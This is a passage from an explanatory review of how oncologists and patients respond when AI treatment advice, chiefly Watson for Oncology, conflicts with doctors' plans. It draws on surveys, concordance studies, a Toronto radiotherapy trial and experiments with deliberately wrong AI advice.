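Oncologists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 had more experience of AI, but four recent surveys of cancer staff do not report asking what they would do if AI recommended a different treatment. The surveys do suggest how often such conflicts are likely to arise. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people working in radiation oncology in late 2025, including 37 radiation oncologists. Of the 68 who used AI, 60 used it to outline structures on scans, but only 16 said it informed clinical management and three said it drove clinical decisions. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a professional meeting, so they probably used AI more than most of their colleagues. Conflicts over the choice of treatment are therefore probably still uncommon in radiotherapy.

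Some clinicians also lack confidence in their ability to judge AI. *National perspectives on artificial intelligence use in cancer care* reports a 2025 survey by the Association of Cancer Care Centers (ACCC) of 168 staff at US cancer programmes. Among those who delivered care, 26% were not at all confident about critically evaluating an AI system, and 34% said they were likely to adopt or expand AI for treatment planning. In ACCC's *The AI That's Already Here*, 80% of survey respondents worried that relying too much on AI would erode clinical judgement.

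*Physicians' attitudes and perceptions toward the integration of artificial intelligence* (Alblewi, 2026) surveyed 132 doctors in Saudi Arabia who treat children with cancer and blood disorders. Most (56.8%) wanted physicians to remain the primary decision-makers, while 34.8% thought AI could do some tasks independently under a doctor's oversight. Neither answer shows what a doctor would do if the AI disagreed with them, because a primary decision-maker can still change the plan. More than half had not used an AI decision support system in the past year.

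*Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to all 42 oncologists in Luxembourg, of whom 25 replied. Most (84%) supported AI as a decision-support tool, and five already used it this way. Most (88%) also expected to bear the main legal responsibility for its errors. That is more pessimistic than the American view, but the American oncologists were asked who should be responsible, not who would be. Three quarters of the Luxembourg oncologists had seen patients who brought AI-generated medical information to a consultation. A conflict can therefore begin with the patient's own chatbot, and then the oncologist doesn't get to decide whether the patient hears the AI's advice.

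Yousef, Shdeifat and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, surveyed 353 medical students and 172 ophthalmologists in Jordan about disagreements between a clinician and an AI over refractive surgery, which corrects eyesight. When the clinician favoured surgery and the AI advised against it, 77% sided with the AI. When the clinician advised against surgery and the AI recommended it, 91% sided with the clinician. Most respondents chose not to operate in both cases, so they may have been following the more cautious advice rather than trusting the AI or the clinician more.

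Hantel and colleagues describe the AI's choice only as a different regimen, so their results do not show whether oncologists would lean the same way. If they did, a negative hormone therapy result would persuade them more readily than a positive one. But it isn't obvious which choice is cautious in cancer, because leaving out a treatment may allow the disease to spread, while a healthy person can usually go without eye surgery at little risk.

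### The case for letting the patient decide

Regimens differ in how hard they are on the patient as well as in how well they work, and the patient is the best judge of how much that hardship matters. Doctors are not very good at guessing what patients prefer. Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, studied patients at ten Dutch hospitals whose pancreatic cancer had spread. Most were choosing between supportive care alone and chemotherapy, which might extend their lives but would bring side effects and hospital visits. No AI was involved. Among patients who recorded a preference in an online decision aid, 37% preferred a different treatment than their clinician did.

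An AI recommendation based on scans and slides does not reflect those preferences either, so the software and the oncologist could agree on a regimen the patient doesn't want.

Honesty is another reason to involve the patient. If a test on a man's tissue suggests he will gain almost nothing from hormone therapy, he would probably want to know before starting it. His agreement means less if the oncologist has kept the result from him. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* argues that doctors should tell patients openly and promptly when they use AI, but that hospitals are unlikely to do so. It also notes that doctors have not traditionally asked patients for permission to use a particular technology.

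Opinion is divided on whether patients should be told about the use of AI in their care or given a choice about it. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, a relative of a cancer patient thought people should have a choice until the technology had proved itself, but not afterwards. Some clinicians saw no need to tell patients. In the focus groups for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, patients' views ranged from wanting a clear explanation of how a system works to thinking consent unnecessary if the outcome was sound. Froicu, Creangă-Murariu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Oncology*, reviewed 15 studies of AI in cancer treatment decisions. Ten dealt with consent, but mostly to the use of patients' data or to taking part in a study.

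There is a stronger case for telling a patient that an AI result contradicts his treatment plan than for telling him that the clinic uses AI, even for someone who thinks routine use needs no special consent. The patient may not care which software outlined his prostate on a scan, but a contradictory result bears directly on the treatment he is about to agree to.

### The case against

Hantel and colleagues call some of the answers "paradoxical" because respondents expected patients to make decisions about AI tools' recommendations but did not expect them to understand the tools. Among oncologists who said that patients did not need to be able to explain a decision model, 34.5% would let the patient choose between the model's regimen and the oncologist's.

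One reply is that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works to consent to it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments of this kind, including the view that consent requires understanding only the risks and benefits. Patients can agree to chemotherapy without knowing any pharmacology, so perhaps they can weigh an AI recommendation without knowing how the software reads a slide.

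Leaving the decision to the patient works when everyone agrees on the risks and benefits, but in many conflicts they don't. If the oncologist expects hormones to help and the test predicts that they won't, the patient cannot weigh the benefit until someone tells him which estimate to believe. To work that out for himself, he would have to judge whether the trial included men like him and whether the laboratory had the right slides. Most of the oncologists surveyed were not confident that they could judge even the first.

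An oncologist who presents both regimens without advice may also be avoiding a hard judgement. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey on proposed ethical rules, one respondent asked whether seeking consent for AI was "just passing the buck" to patients, who have little chance of understanding it and may have no real alternative. In the hormone therapy decision, the patient does have an alternative, because they could refuse the test and follow the guideline. But an oncologist who gives no advice once the result is back can still hold the patient responsible for the choice if the cancer spreads.

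In an interview for Healio's *Physicians express concerns about ‘ethical deployment’ of AI in clinical practice* (2024), Hantel took the most common answer as a sign that many physicians are unsure how to respond to an AI and how to counsel patients about a disagreement. He did not see it as a considered defence of patient choice. His interpretation is plausible, given how few respondents felt able to judge a model. But some may have thought that both regimens were reasonable and the choice was the patient's to make.

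### Facts and values

Whether the patient should be left to decide depends on what the conflict is about. Suppose the software recommends surgery and the oncologist recommends radiotherapy, but their estimates of the likely results and side effects of each are the same. The remaining question is about the patient's values, such as how much he minds one set of side effects compared with the other, and he can answer that better than his doctor or the software can.

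If the software disagrees with the oncologist only because someone mistyped the patient's PSA, the dispute is about a fact, and the oncologist should settle it by checking the laboratory report. It would make no sense to ask the patient to choose between the two recommendations.

Most conflicts probably involve both facts and values. For the 70-year-old man, the oncologist might rely on the trial's average gain from hormones, 3.9 percentage points, while the AI result points to a gain of 0.5. Which estimate is better for him is a factual question, but whether the disagreement matters depends on how large a gain he thinks would justify four months of side effects.

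| Smallest gain he would accept the side effects for | If the gain is 3.9 points | If the gain is 0.5 points | Does the disagreement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | No hormones | No hormones | No |
| 2 points | Hormones | No hormones | Yes |
| 0.3 points | Hormones | Hormones | No |

Asking the patient what he wants could therefore resolve the conflict without anyone deciding whether the AI is right. If he would accept the side effects only for a gain of at least five points, he should skip the hormones whichever estimate is right.

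If his answer is two points, someone has to decide how much to trust each estimate. Let *w* be the probability that the AI's figure is the right one for him, and assume that otherwise the trial average is right. Then:

expected gain = 0.5*w* + 3.9(1 − *w*)

If the oncologist trusts both figures equally, the expected gain is 2.2 points, just enough for the patient to take the hormones. If the oncologist is 80% sure of the AI's figure, the expected gain falls to about 1.2 points and the patient should not take them. The decision changes when *w* is about 56%.

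The patient can supply the two points, but he has no good way of working out *w*. He needs his oncologist's advice on that, because it takes knowledge of the test and the trial. If he hears only the two recommendations, he has to supply both numbers himself.

In real consultations, few patients could name the smallest gain they would accept, and their answers may depend on how the doctor describes the options. "Your risk falls from 9.8% to 5.9%" sounds less impressive than "your risk falls by 40%", though both describe the average result of the same trial. An oncologist can therefore influence a patient's choice without recommending a regimen. It may be fairer to state a preference, explain the reasons, and make clear that the patient can disagree.

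### What patients say they want

Cancer patients seem willing to consider AI advice, and many would then take it to their doctor. For *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men on active surveillance for prostate cancer. They asked the men to imagine that a doctor had confirmed they were eligible for both treatment and continued surveillance, and that an AI then recommended one.

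Only five men rejected a recommendation for treatment outright, and four rejected one for surveillance. But none would have accepted treatment on the AI's recommendation alone, and only three would have accepted surveillance that way. The most common response was to consider the recommendation and then consult a doctor. If the doctor then says the choice is up to the patient, the patient doesn't get the opinion he came for.

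The men gave urologists a median trust score of 8 out of 10 and AI in healthcare a 6. More than half (55.5%) said they would trust AI more if researchers showed it was more accurate than doctors, but only 31.8% said so if it was equally accurate. Chai and colleagues recruited the men mainly through a patient newsletter with about 2,700 subscribers and estimate a response rate of 5.5%, so the respondents were probably unusually well informed. The doctor in the scenario also considered both options suitable, so the choice was more a question of values than a dispute over facts.

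British patients also want a clinician involved. Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, and 36% were unsure about or unwilling to accept its help with their treatment. When asked what would make AI more acceptable, 84% chose an assurance that health professionals would remain involved, and 61% chose a clear explanation of how it works. Some wrote that the "final decision" should rest with a qualified clinician. They were comparing clinicians with AI, so this doesn't mean they would give up their own say in the decision.

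Only 32% of people who reported no understanding of AI were comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with 93% of those who reported a good understanding. Colliver and colleagues take this as a reason for oncologists to learn to explain AI. Explanation may well help, but people who already like AI may also read more about it, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

American patients were somewhat more comfortable with AI. Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, surveyed 330 patients at clinics affiliated with one New York cancer centre in late 2024. About 65% were comfortable with AI helping to plan treatment, 62% with its use for prognosis and 80% with its use for screening. Half had at least some concerns, most often about losing human contact with their doctors or about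 medical errors. The researchers did not ask patients what they would want if the AI and the doctor disagreed.

In focus groups for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, participants wanted an independent medical assessment before trusting an AI diagnosis, especially if their own physician doubted it. Only one said they would trust the AI's diagnosis and go ahead with treatment. Asking for a second doctor's opinion is sensible when the physician and the AI disagree about the facts, because another doctor can examine the evidence. In cancer care, the obvious source of that opinion is a tumour board, where specialists meet to discuss a patient's treatment.

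### Telling the patient about a disagreement

Telling a patient that the AI disagreed can reduce their confidence in the doctor, at least when the doctor recommends doing less than the AI does. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, tested this in a randomised online experiment with 1,606 US adults. Participants imagined having a lung cancer screening scan and received one of four sets of results. In two, the radiologist judged the risk low and recommended another scan in six months, either without AI or with an AI that agreed. In the third, the radiologist gave the same advice but the AI recommended further tests immediately. In the fourth, the radiologist recommended immediate tests and the AI recommended waiting.

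Without AI, 63% of participants chose to wait six months, as the radiologist advised. When the AI recommended immediate tests, only 48% did, and participants rated the radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5. They did not give lower ratings to a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI.

The participants were members of the public imagining a screening test, so the result may not carry over to patients choosing a cancer treatment. If it does, an oncologist who plans hormone therapy despite a negative AI result has little to fear from disclosing that result, because the plan is the more aggressive option. An oncologist who wants to leave out chemotherapy for a woman with a high AI risk score would have a harder conversation, and might be tempted to avoid it by not mentioning the score or by adding the chemotherapy.

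Reactions also varied with people's general attitude to medicine. Those who said they usually wanted everything possible done were especially unhappy with a radiologist who recommended less than the AI. Those who preferred to avoid unnecessary care were less inclined to agree with a radiologist who recommended more than the AI. A patient left to choose between two recommendations might therefore pick the one that suits this attitude, without considering which is better supported. That is a reasonable way to decide a question of values, but a poor way to judge whether a test result is accurate.

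Graus and colleagues describe a practical way to give patients a real choice and still advise them. At the first consultation, the patient received a one-page summary of the treatments, on which the oncologist had marked the suitable ones. The patient could then use the decision aid at home before returning to decide with a clinician. About three quarters of the 227 patients had a pause before deciding, typically of four days, and everyone asked about it said they appreciated it.

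An oncologist who disagrees with an AI could use the same few days to check the test's inputs, read the study behind it and ask a colleague, while the patient considers what he is willing to put up with. Many doctors would have to change their habits to do this. In the Dutch study, 97% of the clinicians who answered a survey valued making decisions jointly with patients, but only 42% said they did so consistently.

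## What has happened when AI treatment advice was used in cancer clinics?

Cancer specialists changed their treatment choice after seeing an AI recommendation in 13.6% of cases in one study and 6.4% in another. In the second study, oncologists working outside their own speciality changed theirs in about 39% of cases. Both studies used Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser that IBM began selling in the mid-2010s and no longer sells. The studies recorded doctors' choices rather than their stated intentions, but neither established whether the changes were improvements. The second used past patients' records, so the choices did not affect anyone's treatment.

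### How Watson for Oncology ranked regimens

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible regimens into three groups: green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had decided what belonged in each group. Reporters from the health news outlet STAT watched one of their sessions for an investigation that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three oncologists and several IBM engineers had to decide what the software should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of the oncologists said it was hard to know whether an option should be green when no trial supported it.

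Watson was trained on the treatment preferences of specialists at one hospital, not on data about how long patients lived. An oncologist who disagreed with Watson was therefore disagreeing with those specialists, though some users thought its advice reflected a wider range of opinion. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told STAT that his team described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

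The studies that Watson displayed beside a regimen came from a separate search of the literature. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but displayed a supporting study of patients whose cancer had. Kang could see that the study didn't fit his patient, but he couldn't find out why Watson had recommended the drug.

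IBM appears to have sold Watson for Oncology without FDA authorisation. In January 2015, Bloomberg (2015) reported that IBM was lobbying Congress to accept that Watson was not a medical device and did not need lengthy clinical trials. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, but *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* reports that the FDA was still explaining which software qualified in September 2019. It is debatable whether Watson would qualify today. In its favour, it did not analyse scans or slides, but Kang's experience suggests that doctors could not always review the basis for its recommendations.

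In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed these came from tests of the system, not from advice about real patients, according to Advisory Board (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that IBM said it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the previous year.

### How often Watson agreed with doctors

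Most research on Watson measured its concordance with doctors' decisions. Researchers entered the details of patients whose doctors had already chosen a treatment, then checked where Watson ranked that treatment. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 such studies. This selection shows how much the results varied.

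| Country | Cancer | Patients | Doctors' choice ranked green | Doctors' choice ranked green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| United States | Breast | 88 | 79% | 88% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| China | Lung | 310 | 35% | 85% |
| South Korea | Gastric | 322 | 73% | 87% |
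| China | Gastric | 235 | 43% | 55% |
| South Korea | Prostate | 201 | 53% | 74% |
| China | Cervical | 246 | 42% | 73% |

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies that gave a full breakdown of Watson's ratings, covering 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was green for 55% of patients, orange for 29% and red for 10%. Watson did not list the doctors' choice for the other 6%. Concordance is therefore 55% if only green counts as agreement, or 84% if orange also counts.

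Some results were much lower. Wu and colleagues give 23.2% as the lowest concordance, from a Korean study of 95 breast cancer patients, but their own table includes a Chinese study with 11.9% concordance for gastric cancer. Concordance in the same Chinese study was 95.8% for ovarian cancer, though with only 24 patients. According to Scientific American, doctors at one Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

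Many of these disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. In a Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, concordance was only 27.5%. About 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, which China had not yet approved, and another 43% because it recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the tumour board preferred a combination. In a larger Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, doctors attributed 48% of disagreements to their own clinical judgement and 33% to Watson's departures from American guidelines. In most of the rest, the treatment was either unavailable in China or not among Watson's options.

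Several studies also found that doctors and the AI agreed less often on treatment for patients over 70 or 75. Doctors who tested Watson in New Jersey thought its options for older women were more aggressive than their own.

### Why concordance cannot show who was right

A doctor and a program can agree on a poor treatment. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean study in which agreement between doctors and Watson on treating metastatic colon cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurance system began paying for biologic drugs. Doctors started prescribing the new drugs, while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy. If the new drugs were better for these patients, much of the earlier agreement was on a second-best treatment that patients could afford.

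Asking the doctors why they disagreed doesn't help much. In *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, a lung cancer study, specialists at the treating hospital reassessed the cases where the hospital and Watson had disagreed and gave reasons for the regimens the hospital had used. They were explaining their own hospital's decisions, so they were not neutral judges.

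A better method is to have other experts compare both treatments without knowing which came from the software. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues did this at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand (*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, 2021). They paired the treatment each patient had received with a green option from Watson, which the treating doctors had not seen. The two treatments were the same in 166 of the 313 pairs, and a panel of experienced oncologists compared the treatments in the other 147.

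| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and equally good | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, doctors' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the doctors' acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel favoured the doctors' treatment in 61 of the 147 pairs and Watson's in 37. Always switching to Watson's option would therefore have made 61 decisions worse and 37 better. The panel found both treatments unacceptable in 28 pairs, or about one in five. For one patient with stage III rectal cancer, for example, it considered both the treatment given and Watson's alternative out of date.

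The comparison probably favoured the doctors. The panel members worked at the same hospital, and they defined "acceptable" as complying with its practices. They sometimes also considered cost. They did not review the 166 identical pairs, so the study could not detect a mistake that Watson and the doctors shared.

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared survival among gastric cancer patients at a Chinese hospital. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's options survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The difference remained after statistical adjustment (hazard ratio 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.52).

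The gastric cancer study doesn't show that following Watson nearly doubles survival, because differences in frailty could affect the result. Doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it, and frail patients tend to die sooner whatever they receive. Statistical adjustment can remove this effect only if the records show how frail each patient was. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a colorectal study, in which patients with advanced cancer had both lower concordance and poorer survival. The doctors in the gastric cancer study also made their decisions without Watson, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had used it.

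### When doctors saw the advice

The largest study of changed decisions took place at a cancer centre in Bangalore, India, run by the Manipal hospital group. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, reports that a tumour board decided on treatment for 1,000 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer. The board then looked at Watson's recommendations and the evidence for them, and changed its decision in 136 cases. Its reasons were recent evidence for a newer treatment (55% of changes), a better personalised alternative (30%), and new insights from patient data and clinical experience (15%).

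More than half of the changes therefore rested on evidence that the board could examine, which suggests that its members were persuaded more than they deferred. But they gave their reasons after switching, and people can find a good reason for a decision they made on other grounds. Somashekhar and colleagues call the changes an "incremental advantage", which implies that all 136 were improvements, but they report no independent check of the new treatments and no patient outcomes. It is also unclear how many changes resolved a conflict between the board and Watson, because the overall concordance of 92% implies only about 80 conflicts. Either the researchers measured concordance after the board had made its changes, or the board also changed plans that Watson already ranked green or orange.

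Some boards would also change their decisions without any AI. In an earlier study of 638 breast cancer patients, the Manipal board reconsidered the cases in which its original decision had conflicted with Watson's recommendation, without seeing that recommendation. According to The Hospitalist, Watson's concordance with the original decisions was 79% for the 514 patients whose cancer had not spread to distant sites, which implies about 108 conflicts. Wu and colleagues list 93% concordance for all 638 patients, which implies only about 45 conflicts, so their figure must include the revised decisions. The board had apparently switched to one of Watson's options in at least 60 cases, up to three years after its original decisions, when newer treatments may have been available. The study of 1,000 patients had no comparison group in which the board reconsidered cases without Watson, so some of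 the 136 changes might have happened anyway.

McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, compared specialists with non-specialists at a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for women from anonymised patient records. They then saw Watson's options, along with data on how doctors elsewhere had treated similar patients, and chose again.

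| | Breast specialists | Other oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reviewed | 78 | 339 |
| Choices changed | 6.4% | about 39% |
| Ranked red before seeing Watson | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Ranked red after seeing Watson | 11.5% | 4.7% |

The other oncologists began with 83 choices that Watson ranked red and ended with 16, so they gave up at least 67 of the 83, or about 80%, when they learned of the conflict. They made about 133 changes in total, so at least 50 replaced choices that Watson had already ranked green or orange. A green label seems to have led some doctors to drop plans that Watson had ranked as acceptable.

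McNamara and colleagues conclude that Watson improved the non-specialists' decisions, but they measured improvement by how closely the choices matched Watson's. A doctor who copied every green option would score perfectly on that measure. The non-specialists also ended up choosing red options less often than the breast specialists did. The two groups did not review exactly the same cases, but the gap suggests that non-specialists accepted some advice that a specialist would have overridden.

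That doesn't prove the specialists were right. Seven of the 88 patients accounted for 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. For two of the seven, the published list shows a specialist choosing hormone therapy for a tumour without hormone receptors. Such tumours don't normally respond to hormone therapy, so either the specialist made a mistake or the list contains one.

Reports from hospitals that used Watson also suggest that doctors relied on it more when they had less expertise. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager at the Thai company that part-owned the hospital. Their patients would otherwise have received a plan from a generalist with little cancer training, so following Watson may well have been sensible. At Jupiter Medical Center, oncologists had already identified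 a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer when Watson recommended it. One of them said the recommendation made him more confident in the choice, but he learned nothing new from it.

At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors while a screen displayed Watson's results. The doctor who ran the programme said that junior doctors could use the data to challenge senior colleagues, and that it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to persist with a different treatment despite the data. This pressure could correct an outdated habit, but it could also discourage a justified override, since the senior doctor would have to contradict the screen in front of the patient. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hospital's doctors also explained both the team's ranking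 and Watson's to patients. Most American oncologists in Hantel and colleagues' survey said they would do something similar.

### Guideline software and language models

Some tumour boards have used simpler software that applies the rules in a treatment guideline. When French breast cancer boards introduced a program called OncoDoc2, the share of their decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%, according to Wu and colleagues. Other changes over the same period may have contributed, and the figures don't show whether the boards were right to follow guidelines more often.

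There can be good reasons to depart from a program's recommendations. When Dutch tumour boards disagreed with a similar program, Oncoguide, they gave reasons such as the patient's other illnesses, unusual features of the tumour or enrolment in a clinical trial. In a separate study of 109 colorectal cancer patients, most of the differences between Oncoguide and the board were not really conflicts, because in 92% of those cases the guideline had no recommendation and the software therefore had no treatment to recommend.

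Wu and colleagues also reviewed 15 studies that compared language models, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with tumour boards. Agreement ranged from 16% for ten breast cancer patients to 93% for 171 prostate cancer patients. It varied even for the same model and disease. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board on 60% of cases in one German study of 20 breast cancer cases and on 90% in another of the same size. The wording of the instructions given to the model may explain part of such differences, because some researchers raised agreement by rewriting their instructions or adding a treatment guideline to them.

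The models disagreed with boards partly because early versions of ChatGPT often overlooked a patient's particular circumstances. In a study of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat, Dehdab and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o sometimes invented information. It also differed from the board on the order of treatments and the choice of chemotherapy, although experts rated its recommendations as largely in line with the board's.

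Wu and colleagues searched for studies in February 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the models in those studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would recommend. Missing information may be a more lasting problem, because a model that receives only a typed summary can't look up a biopsy result or ask the surgeon what the patient is like, as a board can.

These comparisons measured agreement between the model and boards that had made their decisions independently of it. Wu and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at how software influenced doctors' behaviour, so their review can't show how often a board changes its mind after reading a language model's advice.

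### Radiotherapy plans in Toronto

Doctors at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto were less likely to choose an AI-generated radiotherapy plan when they were about to treat the patient with it. Chris McIntosh, Tom Purdie and colleagues reported this in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. Their software learned how to deliver radiation to new prostate cancer patients from the plans of earlier ones (Borfitz, 2021, *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*).

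For each patient, the treating doctor compared an AI plan with a human one without knowing which was which. The abstract, reproduced by Medical Brief, describes two phases. The first was a simulation with 50 patients who had already been treated. In the second, the doctor's choice determined which plan each of 50 patients about to start treatment received.

| | Simulation | Before real treatment |
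|---|---|---|
| AI plans that doctors rated acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| AI plans that doctors chose over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

*AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021) reports the acceptability figures. *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, by UHN, the hospital's parent organisation, reports which plans doctors chose. The fall from 83% to 61% was statistically significant (P = 0.02), although doctors still preferred the AI plan in most cases.

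Hospital Healthcare reported that the researchers could not fully explain the fall and concluded that simulations cannot reproduce everything that influences a real decision. Purdie suggested that doctors' judgement may change when they feel that a patient's care depends on it. The doctors did not know which plan the software had made, so distrust of AI may not explain the fall, unless they guessed from the style of a plan. They may also have looked harder at small differences once the choice mattered, or the second group of patients may have been harder to plan for.

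The doctors were also choosing only how to deliver radiotherapy, usually between two acceptable plans, so picking the human plan was not necessarily a mistake. Even so, if other oncologists behave like the Toronto doctors, they may follow AI advice less often in the clinic than they did in the surveys and the Hackensack exercise.

Princess Margaret went on to use AI-generated plans for most of its prostate cancer patients, according to UHN. Doctors there had been less willing to choose these plans when treating real patients, but the later routine use suggests that this did not reflect a lasting objection to the software.

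### Tests that estimate risk or benefit

A decision-impact study measures how often a test such as Artera's changes treatment plans. Researchers record the oncologist's plan, reveal the test result and record the plan again. A more useful study would also follow the patients afterwards and have independent experts judge the changes. None of the main studies of AI treatment advice did all of this.

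| Study | Had doctors committed to a plan first? | FDA-authorised? | Did anyone judge whether changing the plan was right? | Patient outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, 1,000 cases | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |
| McNamara and colleagues | Yes | Apparently not | Only by agreement with Watson | No |
| Suwanvecho and colleagues | Yes, and they never saw the advice | Apparently not | No plans changed, but a blinded panel compared the treatments | No |
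| Tian and colleagues | Yes, and they never saw the advice | Apparently not | No plans changed | Survival |
| Toronto radiotherapy study | No, they compared two finished plans | Canadian study, outside the FDA's remit | No | Not in this study |
| Language models and tumour boards | Yes, without using the model | No, general-purpose chatbots | No plans changed | No |

A different kind of online tool, which shows experts' treatment choices, gives a rough idea of how oncologists respond to disagreement. McNamara and colleagues cite a study in which 619 health professionals entered 1,018 test cases of metastatic breast cancer into the tool. Among oncologists whose intended treatment differed from the experts', 51% said they would change it. These were stated intentions, and the advice came from human experts, so the figure for an AI test could be higher or lower.

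As of May 2026, a study called DIRECT-AI was still testing whether Artera's prostate test changes doctors' and patients' decisions, according to *(Superceded, Too Long) Artera AI Prostate Test (Documents, Links)* (2026), a blog post on Artera's regulatory history.

When the results arrive, the share of changed plans will be hard to interpret without knowing how many patients had a conflict:

share of plans changed = share with a conflict × share of conflicts in which the oncologist switches

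Suppose oncologists plan hormone therapy for 100 men like the 70-year-old with prostate cancer. If the results resemble those in Spratt and colleagues' trial, about 66 of the men will have a negative result, which conflicts with the plan. If the oncologists then drop hormone therapy for 33 of those men, they will have changed a third of all their plans but followed the test in half of the conflicts. If only 33 men had a negative result, the same 33 changes would mean the oncologists followed the test in every conflict.

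Learning whether the changes were right will take much longer. Spratt and colleagues compared the spread of cancer over 15 years, and a man who skips hormone therapy in 2026 because of a test result may not know until the 2040s whether his cancer will return.

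## How often does wrong AI advice change a doctor's decision?

In experiments, wrong AI advice has led doctors to make the wrong decision in under a fifth to more than half of cases. At the low end, intensive-care doctors failed to stop 17% of unsafe drug recommendations. At the high end, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. None of the experiments asked oncologists to choose a cancer treatment. They used imaginary patients, old patient records or mannequins, and most of the evidence concerns diagnosis, psychiatry or intensive care.

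In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the wrong advice themselves, so they knew which recommendations a doctor should have rejected. They could therefore measure over-reliance directly, which was not possible in the studies of Watson for Oncology.

### Treating patients under a false label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated patients with an imaginary disease. The doctors had more than ten years' experience on average, and general medicine was the most common specialty. Each doctor saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

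The classification was false. In one experiment the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in the other it did nothing for either. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it as the correct rating.

| | Effective drug (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
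| **Recovery with the drug** | 70% | 70% |
| **Recovery without it** | 20% | 70% |
| **"Highly sensitive" patients treated** | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| **"Lowly sensitive" patients treated** | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| **Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| **Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients** | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| **Correct rating for both groups** | 50 | 0 |

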